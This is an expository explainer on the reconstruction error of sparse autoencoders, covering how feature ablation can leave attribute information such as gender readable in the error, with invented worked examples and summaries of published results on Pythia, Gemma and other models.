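# Attribute information in the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders after feature removal

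## What is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It takes the numbers passing through the larger network at one point and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions, each ideally representing something a person can name, such as a profession or a gender. In practice, the rebuilt numbers never match the originals exactly. The reconstruction error is the original numbers minus the rebuilt ones. People who use SAEs to delete unwanted information from a model usually edit the rebuilt part and leave the error unchanged, so some of the information may remain in the error.

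### Activations and features

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector (a list of numbers), updates that vector layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. The vector at a given point is an activation. The main running vector is called the residual stream, and in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, it has 512 entries. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), to the residual stream. These outputs are also activations.

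Reading an activation entry by entry works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition. A model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each property its own direction, a particular mixture of all the entries, and tolerates some overlap between directions. The overlap does little harm when few properties are present at once. If this is right, a better way to read an activation is to find the directions and work out which are present and how strongly.

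An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every direction in a large dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation, W is a learned matrix with one row per direction, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds the directions up, each weighted by its strength:

Sae(x) = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ + b

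Each vᵢ is a learned direction of length one. A feature is a direction together with its strength on a given input, and the reconstruction is the whole output Sae(x). The dictionary has many more features than x has entries. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used 64 features per entry, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used up to about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model.

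Training needs no labels. The SAE sees activations from ordinary text and adjusts its parameters to lower the average of

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Without this penalty, an SAE with this many directions could copy its input using thousands of them, and no single direction would need to have a meaning of its own. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every strength below a learned threshold. All of these methods sacrifice some reconstruction accuracy to make the SAE easier to interpret.

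### What the SAE leaves over

Writing e(x) for the error, the activation splits exactly into two parts:

x = Sae(x) + e(x)

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is defined as e(x) = x − Sae(x), so the reconstruction and the error always add up to the activation x, however good or bad the SAE is. The error is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and it takes a new value on every token. The definition does not require it to be random noise.

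An invented case with three entries shows where an error can come from. Let x be (2, 3, 0.5). The first axis stands for gender, the second for profession, and the third for some property that the dictionary lacks. Suppose the SAE has learned the first two axes perfectly as features, with b at zero, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then lowest when each active strength falls short of its true value by λ/2, since a slightly smaller strength saves more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The SAE therefore assigns 1.8 to gender and 2.8 to profession. Its reconstruction is (1.8, 2.8, 0) and its error is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The last entry is there because of a missing feature. The other two are shrinkage, which the penalty produces even along directions that the SAE has found. (A TopK SAE puts no price on the size of a strength, so it avoids this particular effect.)

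*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error itself and splits it into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it cannot. The paper uses "dark matter" to mean the variation in activations that SAEs leave unexplained.

Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of features active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the usual range. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the error relative to how much the activations vary:

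FVU = average of ‖x − Sae(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An SAE that returned the mean every time would score 1.

Marks and colleagues report that the error of their Pythia-70M SAEs is 1 to 15 percent of the variance, and they call this relatively significant. Their layer-by-layer figures include one attention layer at 17 percent.

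| Activation in Pythia-70M | Variance unexplained | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 4% | 3 |
| Attention outputs, six layers | 8–17% | 127–215 |
| MLP outputs, six layers | 1–15% | 5–160 |
| Residual stream, six layers | 4–15% | 54–108 |

(They divide the variance of the error by the variance of x, which ignores any constant offset in the error. For present purposes that is harmless: an offset that is the same for every text cannot distinguish one text from another.)

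SAEs tend to have larger reconstruction errors on larger models. On Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token, so up to 35 percent of the variance could be missing from the reconstruction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for a public SAE on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Google, and describes this as capturing most of the signal.

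Percentages of variance also make errors seem shorter than they are, because variance is a squared quantity. An error with 15 percent of the variance has a typical length of about 39 percent of the activation's typical distance from its mean. An error with 21 percent of the variance has a typical length of about 46 percent of that distance.

There is a worse problem with FVU, which is that it lumps all directions together. Many language models produce massive activations, a few enormous values at certain positions, and these can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score accordingly. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, then

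FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

The first term is close to zero because SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and the second term has a tiny weight. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33.0 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Qwen is the extreme case, but the Pythia-70M figures above are also totals, and a total can't rule out a large error in the directions that carry a particular property.

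A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data built from known directions. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, which is usually considered reasonably strong, but one of those three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in that simple setting and 43 percent in a more realistic one. Deleting an SAE's "gender feature" therefore removes the SAE's version of gender, which may not match the model's.

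### Two ways to delete a feature

Ablating a set of features S means setting each feature in S to zero, or to its average over some dataset, while the model runs, and letting the later layers compute from the result. The effect depends on what we do with the reconstruction error e(x).

Keeping the error means adding it back after the edit:

edited x = Sae(x) − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + e(x) = x − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ  (sum over i in S)

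Dropping the error means passing on the edited reconstruction alone:

edited x = Sae(x) − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ  (sum over i in S)

When the edit sets features to their averages instead of zero, each fᵢ(x) in the sums becomes fᵢ(x) minus its average. In the invented example, deleting the gender feature gives (0.2, 3, 0.5) if the error is kept and (0, 2.8, 0) if it is dropped. The two results differ by e(x), whichever features S contains. If S is empty, keeping the error returns the original activation, but dropping it still changes what the later layers receive.

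Most recent work keeps the error, though the formulas are sometimes written differently. Tiwari and colleagues write the edit directly as a subtraction from the activation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which concerns models that act on images and instructions, decodes the features before and after the edit, subtracts the first result from the second, and adds the difference to the activation. The offset and the untouched features cancel, which leaves the same subtraction.

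The usual reason for keeping the error is to isolate the effect of the edit. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which works on image models, avoids simply decoding the edited features because reconstruction errors in every dimension would then mix with the effect under study. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) adds the error back so that only the targeted features change.

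In one benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues keep the reconstruction error when they test the removal of a spurious correlation, because they say it can be large and destabilising. They drop it in RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) without changing others (the language people speak there). This choice is pragmatic and rests on a small effect, since including the error frequently lowered the score by about 0.02.

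When the error is kept, e(x) is by construction the same vector before and after the ablation. A classifier given only the error receives the same input in both cases, so the ablation cannot have removed attribute information from the error. This holds at the point of the edit, but later layers receive a changed activation, and an SAE placed there would leave a changed error. The argument also doesn't establish whether the error contained any attribute information in the first place.

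### Gender in biographies

The standard dataset for testing this consists of short online biographies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 occupations, of which professor is the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). Each biography begins with a sentence naming the person's occupation, and a classifier has to predict the occupation from the text that follows. For a registered nurse, that text might mention only the university she graduated from and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender labels come from the pronouns, and the paper acknowledges that this binary scheme leaves people out.

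Profession is the intended label here, and gender is the attribute, meaning the property to remove. A classifier that has learned to associate "she" with nursing will label many nurses correctly by relying on gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to remove gender from the text by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "mrs". They then compared how often the classifier recognised the women and the men in each occupation. The gaps shrank but did not close. With a simple word-count classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. Evidently, the remaining words still contained information about gender. Ablating features is a later attempt to remove such information inside the model, and Marks and colleagues used it to remove gender from a classifier of professors and nurses built on Pythia-70M. By analogy, ablating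 the features that explicitly represent an attribute may not remove all the information about it.

To test whether an edit has removed information about the attribute, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of an activation's entries and predict "female" or "male" depending on which side of a threshold the sum falls. Researchers need to train a new probe after the edit, since an old one can fail merely because the edit disturbed the direction it relied on. Leakage is how well the new probe predicts the attribute from the edited activations. A probe can also take the error alone as its input.

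A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues measured this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They took the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily and used gradients (estimates of how much the output changes when a feature changes) to rank them by their influence on the model's answer. Removing the high-ranked features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the low-ranked ones flipped about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features, even though it changed the probe's output the most.

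After the gender features are removed, a biography's gender may still be readable from the SAE's reconstruction error. A probe trained on the error can test whether it is. If it is, testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the error and measuring how the model's predictions change.

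## How can a small error reveal an attribute whose features were removed?

A reconstruction error with only a few percent of an activation's variance can still reveal gender almost perfectly, because a probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the errors for women and men are along some direction, relative to the noise along that direction. Variance in other directions hardly matters if the probe has enough examples to find the right one.

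### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the results are derivations, not findings about a real model.

Let z be a person's gender, coded +1 for female and −1 for male, with both equally common. Along one direction of the activation, gender appears as

2z + n

where n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance over all directions is about 100. The gender signal 2z has a variance of 4, so it makes up about 4 percent of the total.

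Feature strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE needs a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, one active for women and one for men. Suppose the pair contributes 1.6z and leaves the noise in the error. Someone then ablates both features and keeps the error, which leaves

2z + n − 1.6z = 0.4z + n

The variance of 0.4z is 0.16, which is 4 percent of the gender signal's original variance and 0.16 percent of the total, so the ablation looks successful.

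A newly trained probe can still predict "female" whenever the value is above zero. For a woman the value is 0.4 + n, so the prediction is wrong only if n is below −0.4, which is two standard deviations below its mean. The accuracy is therefore Φ(2), about 97.7 percent, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 instead, the accuracy is Φ(1), about 84 percent.

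| Gender features contribute | Left after ablation | Share of total variance | Accuracy, noise 0.2 | Accuracy, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0z | 1.0z | 1% | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 1.6z | 0.4z | 0.16% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 1.8z | 0.2z | 0.04% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.9z | 0.1z | 0.01% | 69.1% | 59.9% |

At the lower noise level, the accuracy would fall to 60 percent only if the features captured about 97.5 percent of the signal's amplitude.

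The example is conservative about how much noise the error contains. A ReLU encoder that only subtracts a fixed amount from its input would produce 1.6z + n. Since that output keeps all the noise, the error would be exactly 0.4z, and its sign would always give the gender. Biographies also have many tokens. If the same 0.4z is left over on four tokens with independent noise, averaging the errors halves the noise and raises accuracy from 84 percent to 97.7 percent.

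A small trained network shows the same gap between variance and readability. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the complex one for around 5 percent. The network still classified held-out inputs perfectly on both, and because its last step is a linear classification, a linear rule could read the complex property perfectly from that layer. The experiment involved no SAE, but an SAE trained to preserve variance in those activations would have reduced its error far more by capturing the simple property than the complex one.

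### Why training leaves part of an attribute out

The simplest cause is shrinkage, which leaves the strength of each active feature λ/2 below its true value. (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits an equivalent result to Wright and Sharkey.) Because the shortfall is a fixed amount, a strong feature loses only a small fraction of its strength. A feature whose true strength is below λ/2 never activates, so all of it stays in the error. The worked example corresponds to λ = 0.8.

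*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem to the penalty, which the SAE needs to decide which features are present but which also biases the estimate of how strong they are. To measure the bias, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) froze the decoder and the set of active features, then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this test on a toy model with known features. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent with the penalty and barely changed with TopK. A 22.5 percent rise means the original strengths were about 18 percent too low, close to the 20 percent shortfall in the worked example.

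Newer SAEs reduce shrinkage but may not eliminate it. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs, were about 10 percent shorter than the activations. Missing features would also shorten a reconstruction, so shrinkage may not account for the full 10 percent.

An SAE can lose part of an attribute even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. The SAE recovers only the strongest, at 0.3 instead of 0.7, and assigns zero to the others. Calculating the error from the paper's numbers gives a vector of length 0.17 that depends only on the difference between the two lost features. If those two stood for "female" and "male", the error would contain the contrast between them. Cui and colleagues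 prove that SAEs can recover every feature when each is almost always absent, but gender is not that rare in biographies.

There is also the question of what an SAE gains by capturing an attribute more fully. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, write the activation as a sum of components, one per concept. They define a concept's energy E as the average squared length of its component, and C as the fraction of that energy the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

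E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

so an improvement in C lowers the loss in proportion to the concept's energy. In the worked example, gender has an energy of 4 and everything else about 96. Capturing the last 4 percent of the gender signal would lower the loss by 0.16. Raising the captured fraction of everything else by just 0.17 percentage points would do the same. An SAE with limited capacity can easily find better uses for it than finishing gender.

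The formula requires the strong assumptions that the components are uncorrelated, that the reconstruction divides neatly among the concepts, and that the errors for different concepts are uncorrelated. Zehavi and colleagues call the argument a stylised account of an incentive and "not an impossibility result for trained SAEs".

Zehavi and colleagues also measured energies in a Qwen model from which they wanted to remove knowledge of particular authors. The three largest directions of the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three largest directions that remained in the author-related activations after the background directions were removed. The ratio was probably smaller in the activations used to train their SAEs. Those activations were standardised, so their total variance equals their number of entries, and the background figure of 3.8 million is far too large for that.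 Massive activations may also account for some of the gap, since Delisle and Tan found that they dominated the variance of a larger Qwen model. Gender recurs throughout ordinary text, so it may well have more energy than facts about a single author.

An SAE may be even less likely to capture a low-energy attribute if that attribute needs several directions. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests that such attributes are "economically unattractive" to an SAE because they use up several features for little gain in reconstruction. The commenter does not test this hypothesis.

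None of this explains why a feature that already points roughly the right way does not simply absorb the leftover. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for when it won't. Let m be the missing component's value on each input, measured from its mean, and let θ be the angle between its direction and a given feature's. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range that

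(λ/2) × m ÷ variance of m

covers on inputs where the feature is inactive. (Dorrell writes the weight of the sparsity penalty as 2λ; here the weight is λ.) Absorbing the leftover would mean changing the feature's strength across many inputs, including those where it is zero, and strengths can't go below zero. Raising them all to make room costs penalty. The leftover stays put when the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy.

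For gender, suppose the missing component is ±a and a feature is inactive for some women and some men. The absolute value of that feature's cosine with the gender direction must then be at most λ/(2a), so a weaker component can more easily stay in the error. With λ = 0.8, a gender signal of 2 could stay missing entirely only if no such feature exceeded a limit of 0.2. For the leftover of 0.4, the limit is 1, which no cosine can exceed. The two features in the gender pair, each inactive for only one gender, meet the condition exactly.

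Adding more features would not necessarily stop the error from revealing gender. Dorrell shows that a dictionary can be globally optimal while every input has an error of length up to λ/2. In the extreme case, each input has its own feature, which points from the offset b to the activation, and the error is a short vector in the same direction. If b lies midway between the genders, a linear probe could therefore predict gender as accurately from the error as from the activation.

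Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal dictionary learning with no particular encoder. A real SAE's learned encoder may fall short of that ideal. Bal found that some features with almost exactly the right direction never activated when the property was present (2 of 22 in a well-trained toy SAE and 1 of 7 in a public SAE for GPT-2 small), so ablating them would subtract nothing from the reconstruction in those cases.

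### What "information" means here

For a given SAE, the error e(x) is a deterministic function of the activation x, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have more mutual information with gender than x has. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, for an observer with unlimited computing power.

This upper bound is not very restrictive. In the worked example, gender carries one bit of information. After the ablation, the sign of 0.4z + n alone provides about 0.84 bits of that information, from 0.16 percent of the variance.

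Mutual information also ignores the difficulty of extracting anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Their alternative starts from a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X has about Y is

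I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when given X, and H(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer.) If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Computation can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. An SAE's error is the output of a nonlinear computation, so a linear probe may detect something in the error that it cannot detect in the activation. Suppose an activation takes the values 0, 1 and 3 along one direction, and the attribute is present only at 1. No single threshold on the activation can pick out the middle value. If a JumpReLU SAE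 zeroes every strength below 2 and reconstructs the 3 exactly, the errors are 0, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 identifies the attribute perfectly. This is again a derivation, but it shows that an attribute can be present in the error even when a linear probe cannot find it in the activation.

Every claim about leakage therefore needs to specify the class of probes. Linear erasure, for instance, guarantees only that linear probes fail. A broader class may still succeed, though Xu and colleagues warn that complex predictors can overfit the available examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Applying an old probe to edited activations violates that assumption, which is another reason to train a new one.

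### Why the edited activation needs its own test

Training a probe to find gender in the error alone isn't enough to show whether the later layers receive that information. When the error is kept, those layers receive the sum of the error and the features that weren't ablated. Gender can be present in either part but absent from the sum, or present in the sum but absent from both parts.

Three variants of the worked example show this. In each, the activation is 2z + n. The percentages are the accuracy of the best threshold.

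| Variant | Gender features | Other features | Error | Edited, error kept | Edited, error dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction falls short | 1.6z | 0 | 0.4z + n (97.7%) | 0.4z + n (97.7%) | 0 (50%) |
| Other features fill the gap | 1.6z | 0.4z | n (50%) | 0.4z + n (97.7%) | 0.4z (100%) |
| Reconstruction overshoots | 2z | 0.4z | −0.4z + n (97.7%) | n (50%) | 0.4z (100%) |

When other features encode the part of gender that the ablated features miss, a probe cannot detect gender in the error, but the edited activation still reveals it. When the reconstruction overshoots, the error reveals gender only because it cancels the excess from the remaining features. Keeping the error then hides gender, and dropping it exposes gender completely. If the error is kept, the edited activation is the original activation minus the ablated features, so leakage depends on how well those features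 match the attribute in the original activation. If the error is dropped, leakage depends only on the remaining features.

Training does produce mistakes of this kind. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two properties at right angles to each other. The second property occurred in 20 percent of the cases with the first, and never without it. The feature should have captured only the first property, but it mixed in about a quarter as much of the second as of the first, because this mixture gives a lower average squared error. Dorrell's condition also predicts that an optimal dictionary with a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador" must mix some of the labrador direction into "dog".

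The error offsets the mixing in the reconstruction, because the two must sum to the original activation. Using the one-quarter figure and ignoring the offsets, when only the first property is present, the reconstruction contains about 0.24 of the second and the error contains −0.24, which sum to 0. When both are present, the reconstruction contains 0.29 and the error 0.71, which sum to 1. Similarly, if a profession feature had absorbed some of the "female" direction, the reconstruction for a man in that profession would be too female, and the error would be shifted toward male by the same amount.

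Chanin and colleagues also tested for hedging in language models. They added 64 features to trained SAEs and found that the old features lost part of the new features' directions, more than expected by chance, at every dictionary size up to 65,536 features. This shows that real SAEs make such mistakes, but the test did not concern gender or measure what the error contained.

Delisle and Tan found a related cancellation among the features themselves. In models with massive activations, several features jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their unwanted components in other directions cancel. Ablating one of these features disrupts the cancellation. For the features with the largest effects in four models, removing only the components outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole feature. An ablation can apparently expose content that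 previously had no net effect.

Dropping the error stops it from revealing the attribute, but the remaining features may still do so. SAEs tend to spread a general property over more specific features, which is known as feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature for US cities that does not activate on "New York" and "Detroit". A feature for the particular city activates instead and also contains the general direction. A gender feature could likewise fail to activate on "actress". Ablating it would then leave the female component in the "actress" feature, even if the error were dropped too.

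## How much of the error is predictable, and what is the rest?

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation can predict 15 to 72 percent of an SAE's reconstruction error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They did not measure gender or any other attribute in either part. But because of how they split the error, a linear probe cannot find an attribute in the nonlinear error if a linear function of the activation gives that attribute exactly.

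### Predicting the error

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that an SAE's error falls as its dictionary grows, but levels off above zero. If this curve is right, no dictionary would be large enough to capture everything, and Engels and colleagues wanted to know what even a very large one would miss.

They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set of TopK SAEs. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest using R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains.

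The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Engels and colleagues give its R² as 0.70 to 0.95, although their layer-by-layer results fall lower in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active features or the identity of the token, generally did worse. (Token identity did better in the first few layers.)

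The second regression predicts the whole error vector:

e(x) ≈ Bx + c

Here B is a square matrix and c is an offset. The range of 15 to 72 percent comes from this prediction. R² was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active features. The cosine between the prediction and the activation was about 0.5. If B only made up for shrinkage, the two would point in the same direction and the cosine would be close to 1.

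The third regression predicts a larger SAE's squared error length on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error length on the same token by a single constant. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in width grew. Wider SAEs have smaller errors, but their largest errors are mostly on the same tokens as those of narrower SAEs.

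According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector is predictable. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against reading this as half of the error's variance. The published R² is an average over the vector's entries that weights each entry equally, regardless of its variance. Suppose one entry has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains only 26 percent of the total variance.

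Massive activations do not seem to distort these results much. Delisle and Tan found that, for both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the fraction of variance unexplained was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The two parts of the error are

linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = e(x) − (Bx + c)

FVU-nonlinear is the fraction of the activation's variance left unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction. It measures the nonlinear error relative to the activation, whereas the R² of the second regression measures the linear error relative to the whole error.

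In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), FVU-nonlinear stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. The same pattern held for individual tokens. In four other layers, FVU-nonlinear fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but Gemma Scope has few SAEs at those layers, so this result is less certain.

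For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total error as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

The total error is about 31 percent of the activation's variance with 16,384 features and about 22 percent with 1,048,576. Engels and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal for one SAE of the smaller width, so each would be roughly 15 percent of the variance. If the nonlinear error stays at 15 percent, it makes up about 70 percent of the total error at the larger width. These are estimates from the fitted curve, and the limit of 18.6 percent for an infinitely wide SAE is an extrapolation beyond any SAE measured.

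The name "nonlinear error" can mislead. The activation is trivially a linear function of itself, and the reconstruction and the error add up to the activation. Whatever is nonlinear in the error must therefore cancel something nonlinear in the reconstruction. In fact, the algebra of least squares gives

nonlinear error = −(Sae(x) − best linear prediction of Sae(x) from x)

The size of the nonlinear error measures how far the SAE is from being a linear function. An SAE switches features on and off, so it is nonlinear by design and can leave a nonlinear error even if the language model represents everything as linear directions. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the remainder after a linear prediction need not consist only of nonlinear features.

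They also distinguish three quantities that researchers have called dark matter. Two come from circuit graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's output. An error node in such a graph represents the error at one place in the model.

| What the figure measures | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Activation variance missing from the reconstruction | At most 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet; a fitted limit of 18.6% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B |
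| Influence in a circuit graph that passes through error nodes | 39% in an 18-layer model |
| Prompts for which a circuit graph gave its authors a satisfying explanation | About a quarter of those tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The two circuit figures come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. The three kinds of figure have different denominators and cannot be converted into one another. None of them measures how much information about an attribute the error contains.

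### What the error might consist of

To explain their results, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation has the form

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

Each yᵢ is the direction of one of the language model's own features, and wᵢ is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. Dense(x) is whatever a sparse sum of directions cannot represent, such as noise. Suppose an SAE has learned approximate versions of the m most common features. Its error then has three parts:

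e(x) = features not yet learned + Dense(x) + mistakes on the learned features

In the invented example with the error (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), the 0.5 is a feature not yet learned and each 0.2 is a mistake on a learned feature.

They hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes. This would explain why only the linear error shrinks as SAEs get wider, since a wider SAE learns more features but its mistakes may stay the same size.

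The model also explains why a linear function can predict the error's squared length, even though squaring is not linear. If a feature always has a strength of 3 when it is present, it adds 9 to the squared length, and a linear function can match this by giving the feature's direction a weight of 3. The prediction is perfect if all the features are at right angles and each has a single fixed strength. It gets worse as strengths vary or directions overlap, but an error made of unlearned features should still have a fairly predictable length.

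The hypothesis assumes that the mistakes cannot be predicted linearly, but shrinkage is an obvious exception. If every biography of a woman leaves the same small part of the "female" direction in the error, a linear map can predict most of that part. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if the mistakes were predictable, they would underestimate the mistakes and overestimate the dense component.

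They tested their method on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of each kind of error. They used reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features as the activations, so each activation was a sparse sum of known directions. They then passed these through the SAE again, deleting features from the dictionary to imitate unlearned features, adding random noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and adding random noise to the output to imitate mistakes. They estimated the mistakes from the level of FVU-nonlinear, and the dense component from the gap between that level and the limit of the total error.

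| | Estimated dense component | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The numbers are correlations between the amount of noise and the estimate. Each estimate closely tracked the kind of noise it was meant to measure. But this was a fairly easy test, because the noise on the output was random and no linear map could have predicted it, whereas a real SAE's errors depend on the activation.

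A second test failed. Engels and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. They masked some directions to imitate unlearned features and added no noise. The method should have found the same nonlinear error however many directions they masked, but the explained variance dropped and then recovered as that number grew. They suggest that random directions lack the structure of real features.

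The shape probably arises because a linear map cannot cleanly separate a masked direction from the many others that overlap with it. Separating them would be hardest when the masked and unmasked directions have similar weight. If this explanation is right, the method counted ordinary unlearned features as nonlinear error. Nobody knows how often this happens in a real language model, because the amount of overlap between its features is also unknown.

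There is some independent evidence for a dense component. According to Shi and colleagues, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise as a control. Going by the fitted exponents, doubling the width lowers the error by about 3 percent on the noise and about 16 percent on activations from GPT-2 small. A noise-like component in the activations would therefore stay in the error almost regardless of width.

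*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. In an experiment at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a new SAE trained on activations with the directions of these features removed had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Some dense content therefore exists in the model itself. But the original SAE had captured this content in its features, so the experiment does not show how much dense content ends up in the error.

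The fitted limit may also have a geometric cause. Some properties seem to lie along curves (the months of the year form a circle, for example), and an SAE has to approximate a curve with straight directions. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Measures of the activations' geometry predicted how quickly the error fell with width better than layer depth alone did. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial shapes, more curvature left a larger error at the greatest width tested. These results suggest a geometric cause, but Shi and colleagues caution that curvature alone does not prove that some error must remain at every width.

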